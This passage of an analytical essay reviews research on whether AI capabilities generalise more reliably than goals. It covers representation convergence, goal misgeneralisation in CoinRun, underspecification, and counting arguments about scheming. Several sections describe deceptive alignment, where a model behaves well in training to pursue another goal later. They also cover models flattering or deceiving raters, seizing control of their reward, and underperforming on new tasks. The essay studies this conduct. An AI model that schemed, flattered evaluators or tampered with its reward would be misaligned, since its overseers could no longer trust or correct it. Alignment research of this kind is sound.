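It equals 1 if the models agree on every neighbour, and about k/(n − 1) if they are unrelated. Another measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), uses all the similarities at once. Let K_A be the table of similarities between every pair of inputs in model A, shifted so that each row and column averages zero, and define K_B likewise. Then

CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ · ‖K_B‖)

where ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. CKA works much like a correlation between the two tables. It requires the models to agree on how similar things are, whereas neighbour overlap only requires them to agree on which things are closest.

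Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they learned from different kinds of data with different objectives. Much of their evidence came from 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more often the captions it represented as similar belonged to pictures that a vision model also represented as similar. This is the closest experimental counterpart to Soares's premise, because the models learned from very different kinds of data. Several papers from 2026 re-examined the evidence and disagree about how much of the convergence is real.

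Size alone can inflate the scores, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed. For unrelated models, CKA has a chance level that grows roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is the length of the representations. In their 204 pairs of vision and language models, this ratio was as high as 8. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models get more chances at a lucky one. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions, repeating the whole search many times, and taking the 95th percentile of the results as a threshold s₀. The corrected score is

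(s − s₀) / (1 − s₀), or 0 if s is below s₀

After the correction, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The paper concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but found little evidence that they converge on the overall geometry.

Even the agreement on neighbours may be coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection searched for neighbours from 1,024 items to 15 million. The overlap between a vision model's 10 nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a picture of a car may be any other vehicle. In a large one, the vision model's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make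 of car in any pose. Pairs of models that handled the same kind of data kept their agreement as the collection grew. Koepke and colleagues also found that the tendency of better language models to agree more with vision models levels off for recent models. They concluded that vision and language models agree on broad categories but arrange things differently within them.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, argued that the convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods. They linked all the inputs into a minimum spanning tree, the network of links that connects everything with the smallest total length, and counted the links that two models' trees have in common. This overlap generally rose with model size, much as neighbour overlap did. They then gave each shared link a weight that depends on how well the models agree on its length:

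weight = exp(−|log d_A − log d_B| / τ)

Here d_A and d_B are the link's lengths in the two models, after rescaling, and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. The table shows how much of each score remained on average. The weights for a 10% mismatch follow from the formula.

| τ | Weight if the lengths differ by 10% | Neighbour score retained | Tree score retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
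| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | Below 0.001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some of this decline is automatic, because a smaller τ lowers the weight of any mismatch. The improvement with model size also flattened as the test became stricter, which is more informative. Agreement about which items are related increased with model size, but this trend was much weaker for exact distances.

However, the tree score mostly reflects local structure. The tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, since otherwise swapping that link in would shorten the tree. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that these links made up about 88% of the tree links that vision and language models shared, so the tree score mostly repeats a neighbour score with k = 1.

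Shi and colleagues also found a problem with the correction for size. The chance level of a best match over many layers grows with the effective dimension of the representations, and subtracting it can remove a real trend. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction changed the trend in CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of the best match, the corrected trend with model size kept its sign. They therefore consider global convergence an open question. They attribute the collapse in larger collections at least partly to scale, since with k fixed, a larger collection tests finer distinctions. Consistent with this, Koepke and colleagues also found that the overlap was stable if k stayed at one hundredth of the collection.

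We can be fairly confident, then, that capable vision and language models represent roughly the same things as similar. But this supports only part of Soares's premise. His lessons are about how to think and plan, such as not overrating one's luck, and a system could sort pictures into sensible groups without having learned any of those lessons. People also wrote the captions to describe the pictures, so some of the similarity between the models may come from what people choose to mention. A more direct test of the premise would compare how networks represent plans or uncertain outcomes after training in unrelated environments.

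### One task, several circuits

Even if two networks have learned the same skill, they may carry it out differently. Addition on a clock with 113 hours is a convenient case. To add a and b, a network can choose a whole number k from 1 to 112, set θ = 2πk/113, and calculate

cos(θ(a + b − c))

for every possible answer c. Because 113 is prime, this reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the correct answer. A network can get there from the sines and cosines of θa and θb by the usual angle formulas, and any of the 112 values of k will do.

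Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, analyzed small networks that had learned operations of this kind from various finite groups, which are collections of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. They reported that the networks consistently used one general method, of which the clock calculation is a special case, but that the particular circuits each network learned, and the order in which it learned them, were arbitrary. In the clock example, one network might use k = 3 and k = 40 while another uses k = 17.

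Training here converges on a family of algorithms rather than a single one. For clock addition the difference hardly matters, since there are only 113 × 113 questions and both networks can answer all of them. It matters more when a skill must work in new situations. The addition models of Zhao and colleagues, for example, had similar training but differed on longer sums. Two networks with similar scores on familiar problems may therefore have learned different algorithms, and their skills may not generalise equally far.

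### Shared mistakes

Models from different developers are easiest to compare by their behaviour, but two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions however differently they work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) therefore measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and questions that usually had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description. The models' differences from human ratings were also correlated.

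Models agreed more on their errors when they came from the same company or had the same base architecture. On the larger leaderboard, each of these factors raised agreement by about 7 percentage points. But pairs of more accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and, where known, architecture.

Models seem to converge as they become more capable, even in what they get wrong. Soares's account, in which reality corrects different learners in the same way, would explain why models share true beliefs but not why they share false ones. Shared false beliefs could come from, for example, a misconception that appears throughout the text the models all learned from, or a wrong option that a question writer designed to be tempting.

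Faulty answer keys could produce the same pattern. Suppose the key is wrong on 3% of four-option questions, two models both give the true answer to those, and each errs independently on 10% of the rest. Both models would then be marked wrong on about 4% of all questions, although both are right on three-quarters of these. They would give the same answer on 84% of the questions where both are marked wrong. If each instead erred on 40% of the rest, they would give the same answer on 44%. Agreement on errors can thus rise with accuracy even if the models share no mistaken beliefs. The résumé ratings avoid this problem because they have no answer key, but the human ratings that Kim and colleagues used are subjective.

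### Why almost any loss might teach capability

A more general reason to expect capability to emerge from many different set-ups is that it lowers almost any loss. Training environments are rarely what their designers imagine, because some labels are wrong, programs have bugs, and systems find strategies that nobody considered. But a system that understands its surroundings and plans well will usually score better in the flawed environment too.

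Suppose a team trains a system to write programs, but some of the automatic tests expect the wrong output. A system that learns to produce that output has learned something its designers did not intend, but it has still practised reading code and tracing what a program does, and if the tests are hard enough to fool, cheating them takes skill too. The same applies on a much smaller scale, because every line of text or frame of a video game contains regularities that the designers never thought about, and a learner that picks them up predicts better. Designers can therefore get capabilities without specifying them precisely, but they do need to specify the intended goal, because an environment that rewards the wrong thing gives no automatic feedback towards the right one.

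The loss with one term for skill and one for the goal can represent this argument. Suppose there are K environments, and environment j has the loss

L_j(c, g) = a_j(1 − c)² + ε(g − g_j)²

where c and g stand for capability and the goal as before, a_j measures how much environment j rewards capability, and g_j is the goal it rewards. Averaging the K losses gives

L(c, g) = ā(1 − c)² + ε(g − ḡ)² + constant

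where ā and ḡ are the averages of a_j and g_j. The minimum is at c = 1 and g = ḡ. A fault in one environment may change how much it rewards skill, but as long as ā stays above zero, the best value of c is still 1. A fault in g_j, by contrast, shifts the goal that training approaches.

This needs two conditions. The first is that lowering the loss takes skill. If the tests accept an empty file, a system can earn full marks by learning only to submit one. If a developer assigns labels at random, a system can fit them only by memorising them, which teaches it nothing useful about other examples. Capability therefore lowers many losses but not all, and developers still have to choose tasks without easy shortcuts.

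The second condition is harder to establish. Using the same c for every environment assumes that they all reward the same skill. If each instead rewards its own skill, c_j, a system could lower the average loss by learning K unrelated skills. Soares's premise is that a common skill exists and that training finds it, so the formula can't be evidence for the premise. The shared coarse representations are some evidence that networks learn common structure, but they come from only a few kinds of data.

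### What else could make the models alike

Models might also be similar because their developers made similar choices. Nearly all large language models are transformers, and their training sets draw heavily on the same public text. Kim and colleagues could control for the company, and for the architecture where it was known, but not for overlap between training sets. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. Some of the agreement between companies' models may therefore come from a common origin that outsiders don't know about, rather than from convergence between independent runs.

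Selection is another possible cause. Developers abandon architectures and training methods that work badly, and they release the models that do well on much the same tests. Suppose only one set-up in ten leads to broad capability and developers discard the other nine. Every released model will then be capable, even though P(C) across all set-ups is only 0.1, so comparing released models estimates P(C | released) rather than P(C). Experiments that keep every run avoid this problem, and some, such as that of Baherwani and colleagues, show that larger models learn reliably. But their runs shared an architecture and data, and tested a narrow skill.

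Researchers could separate these explanations by training networks with different architectures on data that do not overlap, keeping the failed networks in the sample, and testing every network in a domain that none had seen. If the networks still acquired the same broad skills, shared data would no longer be a good explanation. Shared choices matter less for predicting the next generation of models than for the asymmetry between capabilities and alignment. Developers will probably keep using much the same text and architectures, and capability can be dependable under those conditions whatever the reason. But if common training text makes models' abilities alike, it could make their goals alike too, because that text is full of what people want and how they think one ought to behave.

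## Does the training signal determine what a model aims at?

Soares's premise that a system's goal is a free parameter would be exactly right if training did not pull the goal in any direction, and nearly right if the pull were weak. If training pulled the goal toward something the designers did not intend, the goal would no longer be a free parameter, but the designers would be no better off. Each case rests on different evidence and needs a different remedy.

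### Equal loss, different behaviour

Machine learning researchers call the case of no pull underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training set-up underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on new examples of the kind they were trained on. To detect this, they trained models repeatedly, changing only an arbitrary choice such as the random seed, and then ran stress tests, which examine behaviour that ordinary test examples don't cover. In vision, medical imaging, language and health-record prediction, models with almost the same score on ordinary tests behaved differently on the stress tests.

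D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with structural failure, in which the training data favour the wrong model. One system for diagnosing skin lesions, for example, relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. Using the ink improves the score on such photographs, but the ink won't be there when the system has to make the judgement itself. In this case the pull is displaced, so every run should fail in much the same way, whereas when there is no pull the failure can vary with the seed. Fixing the failure also reduces accuracy more when the pull is displaced. D'Amour and colleagues' findings suggest that developers can impose the behaviour they want on an underspecified model without lowering its ordinary score, but a model that ignores the ink loses some accuracy on the training photographs.

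Language models are underspecified in a way that one can write down exactly. Let p be the distribution of the training text and q the model's distribution. Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them, which is a sum over every possible beginning s of a text:

KL(p‖q) = Σ_s p(s) · KL(p(next | s) ‖ q(next | s))

The loss weights each beginning s by its frequency, p(s). If p(s) = 0, what the model writes after s doesn't affect the loss. If s occurs once in a million texts, a large difference of 5 units in what follows adds only 0.000005 to the total.

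Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested the case p(s) = 0. They trained small transformers on strings such as aabb, which obey two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no a comes after a b. The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it never occurs in training, but a model can still obey the first rule by adding two b's. The trained models obeyed the first rule on such prompts 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 seeds, while untrained models never did. Nothing in the loss rewarded obeying it on these prompts. By adding helpful or harmful examples to the training, the researchers also produced models that had the same test loss but obeyed the first rule at very different rates.

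They also proved a result about in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. For one idealised kind of text, they took a model that has this ability and constructed another that lacks it. The KL divergence between the two can be made as small as one likes, provided the prompts are long enough. Their answers differ only on sequences that are possible but so rare that the difference barely affects the loss.

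In-context learning is a capability, so the loss leaves skills undetermined as well as goals. Since real language models do learn in context, their inductive bias must supply what the loss does not. The free-parameter premise therefore requires both underspecification and an inductive bias that favours general skills more than the intended goal. The 43.7% result shows that inductive bias can favour the rule a designer would have wanted, but not reliably.

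### A gradient towards competence

A review of Soares's post on LessWrong explains how a system could lose a goal during training. For a while, a network in reinforcement learning may be a loose collection of algorithms and rules of thumb that roughly serves some set of goals. The gradient strengthens whichever parts contribute most to performance, and parts that are better at pursuing long-term goals tend to contribute more. The network might change gradually as these parts take over, or it might switch fairly abruptly to a coherent agent. In either case, the agent may store its goal differently from the old collection, and the goal itself may differ. The gradient points towards the agent because it performs better, and has no component that would preserve the old goals.

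This argument is that training does not favour the old goal over the new one. It depends on the training examples being unable to distinguish the two goals when the model switches between them. If developers were still training on examples where the goals lead to different behaviour, the gradient would penalise the change. The reviewer admits to not understanding the problem well and offers no experiment.

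There is now a simple mathematical model of something similar. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, treat a model as a mixture of fixed policies, where a policy is a way of responding to every input. The model follows policy i with probability w_i, and that policy earns an average reward r_i in training. The average reward of the whole mixture is R̄ = Σ w_i r_i. If each w_i is proportional to e^(η_i), then gradient ascent on R̄ changes the adjustable numbers η_i at the rate

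dη_i/dt = w_i (r_i − R̄)

Every policy that earns less than the highest reward r* eventually fades to zero. For two policies i and j that both earn r*, the formula gives

d/dt log(w_i / w_j) = (w_i − w_j)(r* − R̄)

The right side is positive if policy i is ahead and some worse policy is still present, so policy i's lead grows. Barzdukas and colleagues prove both results.

For example, suppose a model follows an incompetent policy 50% of the time, a competent policy with the wrong goal 30% of the time, and a competent policy with the intended goal 20% of the time. Both competent policies earn a reward of 1, and the incompetent one earns 0. According to the equations, by the time training has reduced the incompetent policy to 1%, the model follows the policy with the wrong goal about 82% of the time and the one with the intended goal about 17% of the time. The ratio between them has grown from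 1.5 to nearly 5, even though both earned the same reward. If the intended goal had started with the same lead, it would have gained just as much.

So a goal can shift even when nothing in training pulls on it, unlike in the simple loss with one term for skill and one for the goal. Reinforcement learning can amplify whichever goal has an early lead, so the model's state beforehand matters more than the free-parameter image suggests. However, the equations assume that the policies never change, and gradient descent on a real network can change them.

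Barzdukas and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma 3 1B, a small language model. They fine-tuned it to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answered correctly when a question was labelled A and refused when it was labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. The fine-tuned model used each name about half the time. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning only to questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers regardless of which name the model used. After this training, the model answered as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on the same questions labelled B. When the researchers trained it on questions labelled B instead, it answered as Bob.

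The reward contained nothing about label B, so it did not directly shape the behaviour there. That behaviour changed anyway because it was linked to a policy that did well on label A. The researchers built that link deliberately, so the experiment shows that such a failure is possible but not how often ordinary training produces one.

### Good behaviour as a means to an end

A model might also behave well in training because doing so serves some other goal. If it can recognise training and expects its developers to change it when it misbehaves, almost any long-term goal gives it a reason to act as they want until training ends. Researchers call this deceptive alignment.

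Such a model would get little correction. If a slightly different goal would give the model the same reason to behave well in training, its outputs would stay the same, and the gradient in that direction would be zero. Occasional mistakes create a weak pull. If the model slips on a share s of training examples, and each slip costs an average of d, its loss is higher than an honest model's by

s · d

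If s is one in 10,000, the difference is a ten-thousandth of d. As the model gets better at recognising training, s falls, so in this case greater capability would further weaken the pressure towards the intended goal. Penalising the slips may not help much, since the update could make the model more careful instead of changing what it aims at.

The pull might be larger than this for two reasons. First, working out what the developers want to see takes effort that an honest model could spend on the task, so the honest model may score slightly better. Second, the argument applies only to a model that already has an unintended long-term goal and understands its situation. Before that point, a wrong goal is more likely to show in behaviour, where training can correct it.

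Barzdukas and colleagues built models that had some of the outward features of this problem but did not scheme. One had six kinds of labelled task, and after training on any three, it refused the other three. They suggest that training a deceptively aligned model on a chosen set of tasks might only teach it to recognise those tasks more confidently. In another model, the labels were the years 2024 to 2027. Training on 2025 tasks improved its performance on those tasks but left it underperforming on 2026 and 2027 tasks, and further training on 2026 tasks did not improve its performance on 2027 tasks. Developers who keep retraining a model on recent work could therefore find that it still underperforms on newer work each time.

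### The coin at the end of the level

The standard experiment on unintended goals uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. The only reward was 10 points for reaching it. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agents still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

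Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, and they define it so as to exclude mere incompetence. An agent misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting and yet its movements are more probable under the hypothesis that it is pursuing some goal than under the hypothesis that it is following a fixed routine. They checked the definition in a small grid world by calculating the negative log probability of different routes, where lower means more probable:

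| Behaviour in the new setting | Pursuing a goal | Following a fixed routine |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to where the goal used to be | 14.1 | 30 |
| Gets stuck when the start moves | 72 | 69 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 |

The definition classed the first and third as goal-directed and the second as a failure of capability.

When the coin is always at the end, "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward, so the reward favours neither goal. The researchers then made the reward slightly favour getting the coin by placing it at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the misgeneralisation, and larger shares reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment but varied the range of coin positions instead. Agents trained with coins spread evenly over the last fifth of each level later collected coins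 placed anywhere.

A small amount of informative data is not always enough. In another of Langosco and colleagues' tests, a mouse trained in mazes with the cheese always in the top-right corner later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. When the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes, the share of informative cases needed ranged from 1% to 10%, so there is no single threshold that developers could apply to a language model.

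Abdel Sadek and colleagues also proved that a different training objective, minimizing worst-case regret, removes the danger in principle. Regret is the gap between the reward an agent earns in a maze and the most it could have earned. A single policy can be optimal in every maze, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training brings worst-case regret within a tolerance ε of zero, the agent's average reward is within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the mazes, including one made up entirely of mazes that were rare in training.

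The guarantee depends on finding the worst case. In the keys-and-chests version, their most flexible search did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the highest possible reward from the agent's own record, because agents rarely got high scores. But they argue that more capable systems should be better at finding the situations that expose a wrong goal. If so, capability would strengthen the pull towards the rewarded goal, the opposite of what happens when a deceptive model learns to hide its slips.

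### Which goal wins when the reward favours none

Underspecification suggests that goals should vary from run to run, but Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour in CoinRun was consistent across random seeds. In the flow sense, "go right" was an attractor for their set-up, although it earned no more reward in training than "get the coin". Something in the architecture and learning method favoured it, perhaps because the direction is simpler to learn than the coin. Training can therefore produce the same goal consistently even when the loss does not distinguish it from an alternative.

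The learning method can also change the outcome. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, used an algorithm that kept learning in levels where the coin had moved, without receiving any reward information there. It reports that this agent generalised to the intended goal. The agent had the same reward information as the standard agent, so the improvement must have come from the algorithm and the additional levels.

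It is hard to predict which features an agent will learn to pursue. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more than colour. In this much larger study, they trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, some on one target and others on two in succession, and then offered each agent every pair from a set of 24 objects.

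The training reward did not constrain these choices, but they were fairly orderly. For each agent, Brown and Young fitted a score for each object using three quarters of the pairs, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. They were right 89.73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is some evidence that training produces coherent preferences even where it does not determine what those preferences are. Coherence is the generic property of goals that most resembles capability, but ranking objects in a maze is a very modest form of it.

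The agents also stayed attracted to features of the first target after training on the second, even if the second lacked them. When the two targets shared a feature, the agents' preference for it grew stronger and limited how much they learned to value the new feature, so reversing the order of training could change their final preferences considerably. Soares's evolutionary example is similar, since the desire for food formed before anyone could reason about genetic fitness, and later learning did not replace it.

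Brown and Young then modelled each agent's preferences with a few numbers that change during training in whichever direction would earn more reward. The model predicted the preferences well from the training history alone, including for kinds of history that they had not used to fit it. If something similar works for language models, developers could choose a training history that leads to the goal they want even where the reward doesn't determine it. But a maze agent's possible goals are a short list of shapes and colours, and nobody has such a list for a language model.

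The CoinRun agents also make it hard to say what "the goal" of a network is. Each had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward and guided the actor's training. The critic gave its highest values to positions next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. But when Langosco and colleagues made that wall passable, the actor went straight through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. The actor had learned to go right, the critic had learned to value the wall, and neither had learned to value the coin.

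### When the intended goal costs reward

The reward was correct in all these games. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) separates such failures from goal misspecification, in which developers give a system an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment it describes, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but not better at being right. Training still pulled the systems towards a target, but not the one developers intended. Langosco and colleagues note that a system that has misgeneralised its goal scores badly on the training reward in the new setting, whereas one with a misspecified reward scores well while doing something unwanted.

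If the training signal favors a goal other than the intended one, a model with exactly the intended goal will not have the lowest loss. Suppose human raters choose the more accurate of two answers on 95% of questions and the more flattering one on the other 5%. A model that always gives the accurate answer matches the raters 95% of the time, while a model that gives whichever answer they will prefer matches them every time. The problem therefore arises on the training examples and not only out of distribution, and more ratings of the same kind make the second model's advantage clearer.

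The argument also applies to training without human raters. A model trained by reinforcement learning on millions of calculus problems might do slightly better without any concern for people, if that concern sometimes leads it to think about whether the work is worthwhile instead of the problem. Designers might not notice that they were selecting against good values, because a model with good values might be less agreeable and less single-minded than they expect. Longer and more open-ended tasks make it harder to predict which motives would earn the most reward.

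However, this argument is about the minimum of the loss, and training usually stops above it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a wrong goal can survive training if it rarely reduces reward, and their theorem also applies to the intended goal when the reward is sometimes wrong. If the reward is wrong on a share b of examples and the total reward lies between 0 and 1, a model with the intended goal loses at most b on average. Training that stops within b of the best score could therefore stop at that model. A few errors by raters displace the pull of training from the intended goal, which can change the model's goal but doesn't have to. The danger grows as errors become more frequent and as developers optimise harder.

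### Does anything "hit back" on values?

Yudkowsky argued that reality "hits back" against false beliefs but not against wrong goals. One objection is that developers train models on human preferences as well as on facts about the world. A model that expresses bad values gets a worse score, just as a model with a false belief does, and companies put much effort into collecting examples of safe behaviour. Alignment may also need far fewer examples than capability. Pretraining uses billions of words, while thousands of human judgements can be enough to direct the resulting model to a task such as summarising. On this view, pretraining already supplies the concepts and alignment only has to select the right one, so a weak training signal could be enough.

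The usual reply is that training corrects a model according to the loss, and the loss does not capture what the designers want. A model that successfully deceives its raters gets higher ratings, and one that gained control of whatever assigns its reward could give itself the maximum. The objection shows that training can pull on a model's values, while the reply is that the pull is toward something other than what the designers intend. Both can be true. The amount of preference data measures the strength of the pull, not its direction.

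Another objection is that training a model on a reward does not necessarily make it aim at that reward. Reward changes the network by strengthening the computations that led to it. If developers penalise a model whenever they catch it lying, the update weakens whatever produced those lies, and the model might learn to be honest even though the penalty is a poor definition of honesty. A reward function could then produce an aligned system even if maximising it would be unsafe. Humans are the usual example, since they learn partly from reward signals in the brain but do not generally devote their lives to maximising them.

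The goal misgeneralisation experiments support the first half of this objection. The CoinRun agents received reward only for coins but ended up running to the right, so training does not copy the content of a reward into the agent. If a correct reward can produce a wrong goal, an imperfect reward might produce a good one, but designers could rely on this only if they understood the learning process well enough to know which to expect. The CoinRun agents also had no means of representing their own reward process, so they could not pursue the reward itself. A language model could, because it can read about how developers train models like it.

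Whether training produces a system that pursues high ratings depends on how thoroughly it searches. Such a system would do well wherever ratings were available, so a strong enough search should find it if the architecture allows it. With a weaker search, the result would depend on which computations happened to be active when reward arrived, as the persistence of early preferences in Brown and Young's agents suggests.

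Developers who never train on a flawed signal still need a way to notice when a model has gone wrong, and in the end they rely on human judgement. If they keep adjusting their methods until the results look good to them, they select for models that look good. The flaws in their judgement then shift what the model is steered towards, just as a rater's flaws would. One proposed remedy is to train AI systems to help people judge, for instance by having two systems argue opposite sides. This needs a judge who can recognise the better argument. Exposing a deception must also be easier than carrying one out in almost every case, because a system that optimises against the judge will search for the exceptions.

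Defenders of human feedback answer that people are inconsistent mainly about borderline cases. Hardly anyone would approve a plan they knew would kill them. The training signal could therefore point in the right direction on the most serious questions, as long as the people giving feedback understand what the plan would do.

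## Are most goals that fit the training data misaligned?

When the training signal doesn't determine a system's goal, we might predict the goal by counting the candidates. Many goals would lead the system to do well in training, and most of them are not the one its designers intended, so training will probably produce an unintended goal. If this counting argument works, P(A | C, D) is low even when nothing in training favors a particular wrong goal.

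### From a count to a probability

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, applied the count to deceptive alignment, which he calls scheming when the model's aim is to gain power later. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during each round of training. The argument then has four steps:

1. A model that does well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. It could value gold coins, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself.
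2. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible.
3. So among the possible models that do well in training, more are schemers than non-schemers.
4. Other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

The second step holds only if performing well in training helps a model gain power. Carlsmith is unsure that it does, since training might keep changing the model's goal anyway. A model that doesn't scheme can still be misaligned, because pursuing reward for its own sake is also an unintended goal.

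Most of the dispute is about the last step. Carlsmith points out that most arrangements of car parts are not a car, yet people build cars. He imagines 2^100 schemer-like goals for every goal that is not schemer-like. If each step of gradient descent could rule out half of the remaining candidates, 100 steps would overcome those odds, and a large training run may have over a million. But gradient descent can select between two goals only if they differ in loss or if training favours one for some other reason. Carlsmith thinks the extra effort that scheming takes may create such a difference.

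Carlsmith therefore doesn't rely on what he calls the strict counting argument, which moves directly from "more schemers" to "probably a schemer". Even if a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may have eaten at a Mexican restaurant because he prefers the food. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version: there are many ways to end up with a schemer, so without a good reason to think that training avoids them, scheming deserves substantial probability. He admits that this version is "unprincipled and informal". Considering other arguments too, he puts the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that understands its situation, is somewhat better than human level, and was trained with standard methods.

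### The same count predicts overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, objected that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalise. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function. One that overfits matches the training examples but fails on new inputs, where its outputs can be almost anything. There are far more functions of the second kind, so by this reasoning training should nearly always find one.

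Their example is a network that learns to add two numbers between 0 and 9,999. There are 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible answers, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 functions from questions to answers. The number of functions that fit a training set of 992 questions is 19,999^(100,000,000 − 992), which has about 430 million digits. Fewer than one in 10^180,000,000 of these functions get at least half of the remaining questions right. Yet networks trained on 992 questions learned to answer new ones.

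If we count all functions equally, we learn nothing from the training data about new inputs. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows this with functions that take a whole number from 0 to 18 and return a number in the same range. Suppose we know that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. Then 19^16 functions fit these observations, and each possible value of f(0) occurs in exactly one in nineteen of them, including 0, the value most people would guess.

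Belrose and Pope attribute the error to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give all outcomes equal probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. The results depend on how we divide up the outcomes, which *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates with a puzzle by Bertrand. An equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, and we draw a random straight line between two points on the circle. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we choose its two ends at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the line's midpoint at random inside the circle. Similarly, spreading probability evenly over goals gives different results from spreading it evenly over functions or over settings of the weights.

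A commenter under that post replied that friendly goals are a tiny share of the total under almost any way of counting that doesn't build in very specific information. The post's author answered that very few of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but natural selection can easily favour legs. Developers also put specific information into training through the examples and rewards they choose. So even if the commenter is right about the count, it gives only the starting odds, and the result depends on how far training shifts them.

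It is less clear how much the overfitting example counts against Carlsmith's hazy version. Suppose Bob went golfing, although his city has ten cinemas for every golf course. We would learn that a count can mislead us about Bob, but not much about where he eats. Because the overfitting prediction failed, we do know that training avoids functions with no pattern, which rules out most of the candidates in a naive count. But the CoinRun agents that ran to the end of the level had also learned a pattern, and "go right" is no more like overfitting than "get the coin" is.

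The CoinRun results also partly support Belrose and Pope. When the coin was in a different place in a few per cent of training levels, the agents mostly learned to get it, even though some bizarre rule could have fitted the training levels and failed everywhere else. There may be few realistic alternatives to an intended goal, and developers may be able to identify them.

Belrose and Pope also question whether systems have goals that can be counted. In their view, a system learns habits that depend on the context, and a goal is a label people use to summarise them. Whether frogs aim at flies or at small black dots made no difference to their evolution, because they got fed either way. Likewise, developers only need a system to behave correctly in the situations it is likely to meet. But those situations may differ from the ones in training, and Belrose and Pope acknowledge that it is an open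 question which habits would prevail there. They still put the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

### Weighting the candidates

Several commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay defended a corrected count that weights each candidate by how strongly training favours it. One way to get such weights is to count the network settings that compute each function, instead of counting each function once. Suppose a network has n parameters, each with two possible values. If a function needs k of them to have particular values and the rest can be anything, then 2^(n−k) of the 2^n settings compute it, a share of 2^(−k). Simpler functions need fewer particular values, so more settings compute them. We can weight goals the same way by describing each one in bits (zeros and ones) and giving a description of b bits the weight 2^(−b).

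Suppose that one intended goal and 1,000 unintended goals all fit the training data. With equal weights, the intended goal has a probability of 1/1,001. If its description takes b bits and each of the others takes u bits, the probability becomes

P(intended) = 2^(−b) / (2^(−b) + 1,000 · 2^(−u)) = 1 / (1 + 1,000 · 2^(b−u))

| Length of the intended goal's description | Probability of the intended goal |
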